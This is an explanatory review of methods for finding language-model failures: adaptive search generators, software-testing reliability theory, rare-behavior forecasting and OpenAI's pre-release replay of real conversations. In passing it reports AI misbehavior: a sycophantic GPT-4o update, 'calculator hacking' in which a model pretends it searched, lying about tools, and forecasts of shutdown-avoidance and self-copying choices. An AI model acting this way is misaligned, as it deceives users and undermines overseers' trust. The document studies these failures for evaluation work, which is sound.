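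The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment on four models in which Song and colleagues removed parts of SEA. When SEA chose paragraphs at random, the overall error rate barely rose as the search went on. It rose more when SEA followed source errors, and most when SEA also dropped unproductive source errors. GPT-4o wrote the questions in every case, so the improvement must come from the choice of paragraphs.

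Five students compared 1,000 answers with the paragraphs they came from and found every answer correct. This check can miss questions that make sense only to someone who has the paragraph. For example, "In what year did the club move to its new stadium?" has a correct answer in an article about one football club, but nobody could answer it without knowing the club.

A search that follows errors may also move towards obscure subjects. If a model doesn't know the history of one minor football club, it probably doesn't know that of similar clubs either. The original version of AutoBencher mostly kept to popular articles, but SEA's algorithm has no such rule. The failures it finds are real gaps in knowledge, though many could concern facts that few people would ask about.

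### Testing where the result is hardest to predict

*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) presents ACE, a search for a model's strengths as well as its failures. ACE estimates the model's score on many capabilities while testing only some of them.

In the ACE experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini divided mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, and wrote 8,529 problems, or about 109 per capability. ACE turns the description of each capability into an embedding and reduces it to a point on a two-dimensional map. It tests two capabilities chosen at random, then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score at every other point and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The predictions rely on nearby capabilities having similar scores.

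ACE then tests the capability with the most uncertain prediction, or the one whose result should most reduce the uncertainty across the whole map. Suppose it has measured one capability exactly. In a simple version of the model, the uncertainty at a distance d from that point is

1 − e^(−d²).

The formula gives 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.98 at a distance of 2, so the program tests the more distant capability. The formula doesn't include the target's score, which affects the choice only when the program re-estimates how quickly scores change across the map. ACE therefore resembles adaptive random testing, except that it moves away from everything it has tested, including failures.

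Testing 20 of the 78 capabilities instead of all of them would save about 6,300 questions per model. Afkanpour and colleagues also tested models on every capability. Among the five models they compared most closely, OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the strongest overall. o3-mini was slightly better at geometry and probability, and Claude at linear algebra and differential equations.

The method depends on the map placing capabilities with similar scores close together. Afkanpour and colleagues showed that capabilities from the same area of mathematics tend to be close, but capabilities that share a topic may not have similar scores. For example, a model that makes mistakes with large numbers could fail in several distant parts of the map and do well between them. ACE would then need more tests to make good predictions.

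### Evolving requests to an assistant in a car

In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) used evolutionary search, which software testers had long applied to other programs. Two of their targets were assistants that recommend places to drivers, one open-source and the other from BMW, where most of the researchers work.

Thirteen features describe each request. They cover its content, such as the type of place, the cuisine and the minimum rating, its style, such as politeness or slang, and disturbances such as missing words and misspellings. Testing all 11,664,000 possible combinations at five seconds each would take almost two years.

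The search starts with 20 random combinations of features, and GPT-4o mini turns each into a short request. For example, an Italian bar with a rating of 4 and a polite tone becomes "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4". The program favors the requests that received the worst answers and exchanges features between them to make new ones. An Italian restaurant rated 4 and a German bar rated 5 can produce an Italian bar rated 5. The program also changes some features at random to introduce values that the current requests don't contain. It removes requests that are too similar to others.

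Because the program selects the features of each request, it can check much of the answer against them. If the request specifies a rating of at least 4 and the assistant suggests a restaurant rated 3.5, a simple comparison can show the error. This check is valid only if the written request still contains the feature. If a disturbance has removed the word "Italian", suggesting a German restaurant isn't the assistant's error. GPT-4o mini judges the rest of the answer.

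With 1,000 tests per run, the search found on average 2.5 times as many failures as the baselines, and up to 4.3 times. These figures also include a third system, which Sorokin and colleagues tested for unsafe answers. One baseline chose its tests at random, so the result is good evidence that steering the search finds more failures, but it doesn't show that the search found more kinds of failure.

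The same researchers later concluded that the original search had found only a narrow set of failures. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, they regularly replaced some of the requests that had not caused a failure. One version drew the replacements at random, while another drew several candidates for each replacement and kept the one furthest from the failures found so far. They ran more than a million tests on five systems, including two assistants that control a car's windows, lights and heating. Both new versions found fewer failures than the original search, but more types of failure on all five systems. The version that kept the furthest candidate gave the best balance between the number and variety of failures.

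### Training the generator to find failures

The generator can also learn from the results. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, tested models that answer questions about images. They trained a small generator by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. In the main experiment, the generator and the target both started as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and only the generator changed.

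The generator wrote two questions about each of 1,000 photographs. For each question, the reward was

a × (D + F) if the question was valid and the target answered it wrongly,

0 if the question was valid and the target answered it correctly,

−b if the question was invalid,

where a and b are fixed positive numbers. D measures how much the question's meaning differs from earlier questions that the target failed on the same photograph. F is 1/(1 + m), where m is the number of stored questions with the same opening, such as "How many". After nine such questions, the next one earns an F of only 0.1.

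A larger model judged the questions and answers during training, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged the final results.

| Method in Jain and colleagues | Valid questions the target failed | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 32.2% | 109 |
| Best prompting method | 39.9% | 107 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 126 |
| Training on older failure benchmarks, then reinforcement learning | 50.7% | 109 |

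The last column counts the distinct skills needed to answer the questions, such as reading signs or comparing parts, whether or not the target failed them. The trained generator tested 17 more skills than the untrained one, but it did not necessarily find 17 more failure regions. On skills that only the reinforcement learning methods covered, such as spotting damage, the target failed about half of the questions.

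Human reviewers agreed with Gemini on whether a question was valid in 80% of cases, and on whether the target had failed in 75%. The disagreement rates, 20% and 25%, are large compared with reinforcement learning's lead of about eight points over the best prompting method. Jain and colleagues report that their human study supports the improvement, but its exact size is uncertain.

All the targets were small. When the researchers trained the same generator against Qwen3-VL-8B, a larger and newer model, the failure rate was only 29.4%. A larger generator raised the rate to 39.0%. A low failure rate may therefore mean that the target is strong or that the generator is weak.

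### What the discovered error rate measures

Jain and colleagues also trained the generator with parts of the reward removed. The result shows why a high discovered error rate can be misleading. In the last column, higher numbers mean more varied question openings.

| Reward | Valid questions the target failed | Skills covered | Variety of openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for variety | 66.7% | 108 | 0.16 |
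| Reward for new meanings | 56.5% | 118 | 0.19 |
| Reward for new meanings and openings | 47.6% | 126 | 0.53 |

Without a reward for variety, the generator had the highest failure rate but kept returning to the same few types of question.

The discovered error rate is an average over the tests that the search chose. If a share s_r of the tests falls in region r, and the target fails a share f_r of the tests there, the rate is the sum of s_r × f_r over all regions. A search can raise the rate by moving more tests into a region where it has already found that the target often fails. In the invented example below, two searches test the same model.

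| Region | Model's failure rate | Share of search A's tests | Share of search B's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date arithmetic | 80% | 70% | 30% |
| Legal citations | 40% | 0% | 30% |
| Everything else | 3% | 30% | 40% |

Search A has a discovered error rate of 57%, compared with 37% for search B, but only search B found the problem with legal citations.

A search can also raise the failure rate by using harder questions, without revealing a new weakness. As with the longer phone-bill problems of Mirzadeh and colleagues, more steps give the model more chances to make a mistake.

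The questions in the study by Jain and colleagues became more complicated during training. In one, the target had to identify the traffic light immediately to the left of a train and south-west of the stop sign above it. A wrong answer to such a question is a real error, and a robot or a driver's assistant may need to understand similar descriptions. But the target could fail because it can't recognize traffic lights, confuses directions, or loses track of a long sentence. Simpler questions about the same photograph would help distinguish these explanations.

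Giving the questions to other models is another useful check. Song and colleagues tested most of their models on the questions that SEA found for the others. The set built for DeepSeek-V3 was difficult for other models too, while the sets for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were easier. Questions that most models fail may be hard or faulty, but if one model fails a set that similar models pass, it more likely has a specific weakness.

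The discovered error rate helps measure the cost of finding failures. At up to $0.10 per test and an average error rate of about 40%, each failure that ProbeLLM reports in Grok 4.1 Fast would cost at most about $0.25. This measure is useful to a developer who needs examples for training. The error rate is a fair comparison of two searches only if they use the same target, generator, judge and starting questions. Even then, the developer should also count how many separate failure regions still produce failures on new tests.

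## Whether testing finds failures before users do

A developer who has found several failure regions can't use the discovered error rate to tell which ones users will encounter, because the rate comes from tests the search selected rather than from ordinary use. Software engineers had a similar dispute in the 1980s and 1990s over whether to test programs by looking for faults or by imitating ordinary use.

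### Hunting for faults or sampling ordinary use

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, examined partition testing, the most trusted way of finding faults. The tester divides the possible inputs into classes, such as one for each feature of the program, and tries one or a few inputs from each. CheckList's table of capabilities works in much the same way. The rival method, random testing, draws inputs from the usage distribution, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in practice.

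If the program fails on a share θ of ordinary inputs, the chance that n random tests reveal at least one failure is

1 − (1 − θ)^n.

If the tester instead runs n_i tests in class i, where the failure rate is θ_i, the chance is

1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × …,

with one factor for each class.

Suppose inputs fall into 25 classes that people use equally often, and all the failures lie in one class, where a quarter of the inputs fail. The overall failure rate is then 1%. With 25 random tests, the tester has a 22% chance of seeing a failure. Running one test in each class raises this only to 25%. But a tester who already suspects the right class and runs all 25 tests there has a 99.9% chance.

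Hamlet and Taylor found the same pattern when they simulated an earlier model of the two methods with many other settings. Random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. They concluded that dividing up the inputs helps only if it leads the tester to run more tests where failures are likely. They recommended "suspicion testing", which means running extra tests on suspect code, such as code that the least experienced programmer wrote or that somebody changed late in the project. The search algorithms of 2025 and 2026 also run more tests where failures seem likely, but they use earlier failures to choose those places.

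Finding failures and showing that few remain are different jobs, however. To be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs

ln 0.01 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 4.6 million

tests drawn from ordinary use, without a single failure. One successful test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. Tests that once exposed faults are even less reassuring, because developers have already repaired those particular faults.

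The oracle problem makes the larger number almost meaningless for a language model. A judge that wrongly rejects one correct answer in 1,000 would report about 4,600 failures even if all 4.6 million answers were correct.

### The failures left after repairs

In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) compared "debug testing", which looks for faults, with "operational testing", which imitates ordinary use. Because testers usually fix the faults they find, the researchers compared the methods by how often the program would still fail in use afterwards.

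A hypothetical example shows why this measure matters. One query in 1,000 falls in region A, where the model fails half the time, and one in a million falls in region B, where it always fails.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in ten million queries | 5,000 | 10 |
| Chance that 10,000 random queries include a failure | 99% | 1% |
| Failure rate among tests aimed at the region | 50% | 100% |

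If a search finds only B, fixing it prevents 1/500 as many failures as fixing A would. But any program that scores regions by their failure rate will rank B above A.

The severity of a failure matters as well as its frequency. Frankl and colleagues deliberately left out the consequences of failures and suggested studying each level of severity separately. If region B consists of questions about the safe dose of a drug, and a wrong answer there does more than 500 times as much harm as one in region A, the developer should fix B first.

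In their model, a failure region contains only inputs that fail. Let q_i be the chance that an ordinary query falls in region i, and d_i the chance that one test does. After T tests, with every discovered region repaired, the expected failure rate in use is the sum over all regions of

q_i × (1 − d_i)^T.

For operational testing, d_i equals q_i, so the tester tends to find the most common failures first. Debug testing is better if its tests are more likely than operational tests to hit every region, but they may hit some regions more often and others less often.

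In one case that Frankl and colleagues worked out, a program has one large failure region and 19 small ones. Users hit the large one once in 1,000 uses and each small one once in 10,000. The debug tester divides the tests equally among 20 classes of input, each containing one region. Tests aimed at the large region's class hit that region 5% of the time, but the tests almost never hit the small regions. The table gives the expected number of failures per 100,000 uses after the repairs.

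| Tests run | Operational testing | Debug testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 290 | 290 |
| 400 | 250 | 226 |
| 1,318 | 193 | 193 |
| 10,000 | 70 | 190 |

Debug testing does better at first because it quickly finds the large region. It then stops making progress, while operational testing slowly finds the small ones. The better method depends on how many tests the developer can run and where the failures are.

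In the opposite case, which Frankl and colleagues called the "debugger's nightmare", the program has many failure regions that tests hit easily and users almost never do. Testers keep finding and fixing failures, but the program becomes hardly any more reliable. Automated search seems especially prone to this, since a generator can produce strange questions indefinitely.

When a program already fails very rarely, operational testing has almost no chance of finding a failure to fix. Debug testing is then the only method that might improve the program, although it can't show how reliable the program has become.

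In the model, testers notice every failure, and each repair removes a whole region without causing new failures. Neither assumption is reliable for language models. Ribeiro and Lundberg's first repairs often caused new errors, so fixing a rare region could cause failures in a common one.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A test with no failures is still informative if some queries came closer to failing than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used these differences to forecast what would happen with far more queries than the test included.

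A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that it produces the unwanted behavior. A query might produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, so a single attempt would almost certainly look safe. The method has four steps.

1. Estimate p for each test query. The tester can sample many answers and count how many show the behavior. For one specific answer, the tester can instead calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.
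2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the share of queries scoring at least that high.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller share that corresponds to a larger number of queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the upper tail approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape called a Gumbel distribution, for which, at high scores,

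log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

The constants a and b come from the fit, and a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. To forecast the score that one query in n will exceed, set the share equal to 1/n and solve:

ψ_n = −(log n + b) / a.

(The paper has a minus sign before b in this last step, apparently by mistake.) The corresponding probability is

p_n = exp(−exp(−ψ_n)).

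Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1%. Those two points determine the line, though the real method uses ten points.

| Queries | Elicitation probability exceeded by one query in that many | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 12.9% | Forecast |

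A developer who saw no failures in the test could expect the worst of 100,000 similar queries to produce the behavior about one time in eight.

The total risk can be high even if the risk from each query is low. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk by combining the measured probabilities with the extended line.

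### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues mainly tested whether Claude models from 2024 would give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

Across all settings, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had larger errors and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

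The forecasts' average error across the settings was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If 72% of those same forecasts were within one power of ten, the others must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. The researchers acknowledge that fitting a line to only ten scores makes the result sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence or keyword. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, and 75% of the forecasts were correct about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

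They also forecast how often a model given various instructions would choose multiple-choice answers that involved seeking power, avoiding being shut down or copying itself elsewhere. These experiments all concern safety, so they don't show that the method can forecast wrong answers. The method would probably suit rare, serious mistakes, such as an assistant deleting the wrong file, better than ordinary arithmetic errors. If a model already gets some test questions wrong every time, their elicitation probability is 100%, so there is no higher probability to forecast.

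Even an accurate forecast doesn't identify which kinds of queries will cause the failure. It also depends on the assumption that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues changed only the number of queries, so they did not test what happens if users ask about something new. A developer could take test queries from past conversations, but queries that a search program has steered towards failure would violate the assumption from the start.

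### Failures that users made famous

In mid-2024, people shared screenshots in which ChatGPT counted two r's in "strawberry". Around the same time, users noticed that several leading chatbots said 9.11 was larger than 9.9. In September 2025, many people asked chatbots for the seahorse emoji. There isn't one, but the chatbots often said there was and printed a string of other animal emojis instead.

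Tests covered closely related skills years before the first two cases. LMentry, a 2022 benchmark, included questions about which of two words has more letters, and DeepMind's 2019 collection of mathematics questions included comparisons of decimals. A tester could therefore have found both failures with templates a few lines long. The seahorse emoji is a better example of a failure that users found first. Many people also wrongly remember that emoji existing, so it would have suited a test of popular misconceptions, but none of the well-known tests seems to have included it.

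OpenAI knew about the strawberry problem. When it announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed the model solving a cipher whose answer was "There are three R's in strawberry". Models that reason step by step can spell out a word before counting its letters, which makes this error much less likely. There is less public evidence of what developers did about the other two.

Screenshots can't establish how well current models answer these questions. Answers vary from run to run, and people tend to share only the funny ones. The questions have also been online long enough to enter the training data, so a model might give the right number of r's in "strawberry" and still miscount the letters of another word. Testing models on several hundred unfamiliar words and decimals would be more informative than repeating the famous questions.

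These cases are also a biased sample of the failures users encounter. Anyone can count the three r's in "strawberry", so the mistake is obvious and easy to share, but a user who gets a wrong date in a history essay may never find out. Users also face the oracle problem of knowing whether an output is correct, so they are likely to miss the errors they most need a tester to catch.

The most serious public example from 2025 concerned a model's conduct rather than its abilities. In April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse what they said, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI reported in May that the update had done well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve the release measured flattery, and OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable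 results. It promised to add tests for flattery and to treat such problems as reasons to block a release.

The trial shows the risk of relying on ordinary use alone to find failures. Real users asked real questions, but the company was measuring whether they liked the answers, and representative inputs don't help much if nobody checks for the failure.

### Replaying real conversations before release

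*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later OpenAI method that also uses real inputs but adds the checks. The company replays old conversations using a model it has not yet released.

1. A program takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes information that identifies the user, and cuts each one off after a user's message.
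2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Other models search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. A judge with fixed instructions counts how often each listed kind occurs. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, the same judge applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

This study is one of the few that compare failures predicted before release with those later seen in use. It used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases of the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers settled on their forecasts for 20 categories before looking at the real rates, although they had improved their software after the model's release.

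OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

Williams and colleagues compared the replays with "challenging prompts", which are also real messages, but ones OpenAI had selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. The tests a search program keeps are similar. The researchers looked at behaviors that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. In the categories that both methods covered, the replays predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, while the challenging prompts did so 54% of the time, hardly better than chance.

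A sim­pler forecast, which takes much less work than the replays, was harder to beat. It is that each behavior will be as common as it was with the previous model. The table shows how many categories the replays predicted better for GPT-5.4.

| Forecast that the replays had to beat | Categories in which they did |
|---|---|
| Challenging prompts | 6 of 9 |
| Previous model's rate, all categories | 11 of 20 |
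| Previous model's rate, categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 of 11 |
| Previous model's rate, categories that changed less | 3 of 9 |

Overall, Williams and colleagues found no statistical evidence that replaying conversations was better than reusing the old rates. Replays seem most useful when a behavior changes noticeably, which is also when a developer most needs a warning. But the developer doesn't know beforehand which behaviors will change.

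The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as if it had searched. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so the main problem was that the replay software behaved differently from the real product. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the product.

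Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replays can find something new. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have revealed it before release if OpenAI had been using the method then. But this is only one behavior, and a fairly common one.

### What replays can miss

The same judge produced both the forecast failure rates and the rates measured after release. If it misses a kind of failure, both rates will be too low, and the forecast will still look accurate. The study therefore shows that the judge's verdicts before release predict its verdicts afterwards, but not that they predict the failures users experienced.

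*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists the categories OpenAI tracks. About half concern forbidden content, such as violence or hate. Others concern dishonesty, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work. Fabricated facts come closest to a failure of capability, but no category covers wrong answers in general. OpenAI says the study's method could measure any property of a model in use. To measure errors in general, it would need a judge that can recognize a wrong answer to any question people ask.

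Testing can also miss failures because they are rare. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A replay of a million conversations would produce about 500 failures in region A of the earlier example, but would miss region B entirely 37% of the time.

The sample also left out business customers, programmers who use OpenAI's models through their own software, coding agents, and conversations with attached files. The replays could therefore miss failures with long documents or large codebases, even if these are common in use. People's habits also change. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category of misbehavior, the rate varied more while a model was in service than from one model to the next, though changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this.

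Replayed conversations look much more like real use than ordinary tests do. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, it answered yes for 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conversations from every group of standard evaluations, including mathematics and programming benchmarks. For replays, the figure was 5.1%, according to OpenAI. The model seemed to rely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. High benchmark scores may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model handles the untidy requests people actually make.

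### Agents and public conversations

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can use tools. A coding agent may read hundreds of files and change some of them, and the files will have changed again by the time of the replay. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, and records of earlier tool responses.

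*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a similar check for customer-service agents, with simulated customers instead of replayed conversations. A batch of 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes. It caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the software to interpret them. But any tool that could change a customer's records returned an invented response, so the test couldn't reveal delays, lost data or unwanted side effects in the real system.

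Researchers outside the large companies can't replay private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users had agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. The rates of misbehavior in the new replies were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates 95% of the time.

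That is a surprisingly good result for conversations two or three years out of date, two-thirds of which contain no more than two messages from the user. But errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents than in the others. Old chats contain little of the work that people now give to agents, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often that work goes wrong.

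Sheahan and Carroll also compared models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, then checked the results against those from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to provoke serious misconduct. Eleven models appeared in both sets of results, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. Tests designed to provoke failures can apparently rank models much as ordinary conversations do, but this doesn't mean that the two methods found the same failures. The researchers suggest that common faults, such as made-up facts and poor instruction following, may account for much of the agreement.

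### Rare regions and unexpected contexts

Users send far more queries than any tester can check. At ten million queries a day, a user will reach region B about two and a half hours after release, on average. A developer sampling queries before release would need to check about three million for a 95% chance of seeing one failure. A search program might find one in a dozen tests, but only if its generator produces queries on the relevant subject. This difference in the number of tests is the strongest reason to search, particularly for failures that would do serious harm the first time they occur.

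The objection is that a program can search in the wrong place. Jones and colleagues point out that methods that optimize for a behavior can find examples too rare to occur in practice and can miss behaviors that do occur. Most of the search programs described earlier start from benchmark questions, encyclopedia articles or a list of features. Users bring half-finished spreadsheets, contradictory instructions from an employer, or questions that depend on something they said an hour earlier. A failure that occurs only in such situations may be common in use and still not be triggered by any input a generator would propose.

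Replays test a new model in some of those contexts, but only the ones that users brought to an earlier model. If the new model can plan a wedding or manage a company's accounts, people will start asking it to, and replaying old conversations won't reveal the mistakes it makes on those tasks.

No published study seems to have directly measured how often search finds capability failures before users do. A developer could measure this by finalizing a list of failure regions before release, then having people identify the wrong answers in a random sample of real conversations after release. If 200 of 1,000 wrong answers fell in the listed regions, the search would have covered 20% of the failures. Williams and colleagues showed that a company can make such a comparison, but they compared types of misbehavior rather than regions of wrong answers.

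A rough estimate of how often users will see a failure would help developers decide what to fix. Once a search has described a region and measured the failure rate there on new tests, the developer can count how many real messages fit the description and multiply their share of the sample by the failure rate. In 100,000 messages, a region as common as A would have about 100 matches, while one as rare as B would probably have none. Counting matches is much easier than looking for errors in the same sample, because the judge only has to recognize the kind of question, not know the answer. The estimate could be wrong if users' questions in the region are easier or harder than the generator's, so the developer should also run the model on some of the matching messages.
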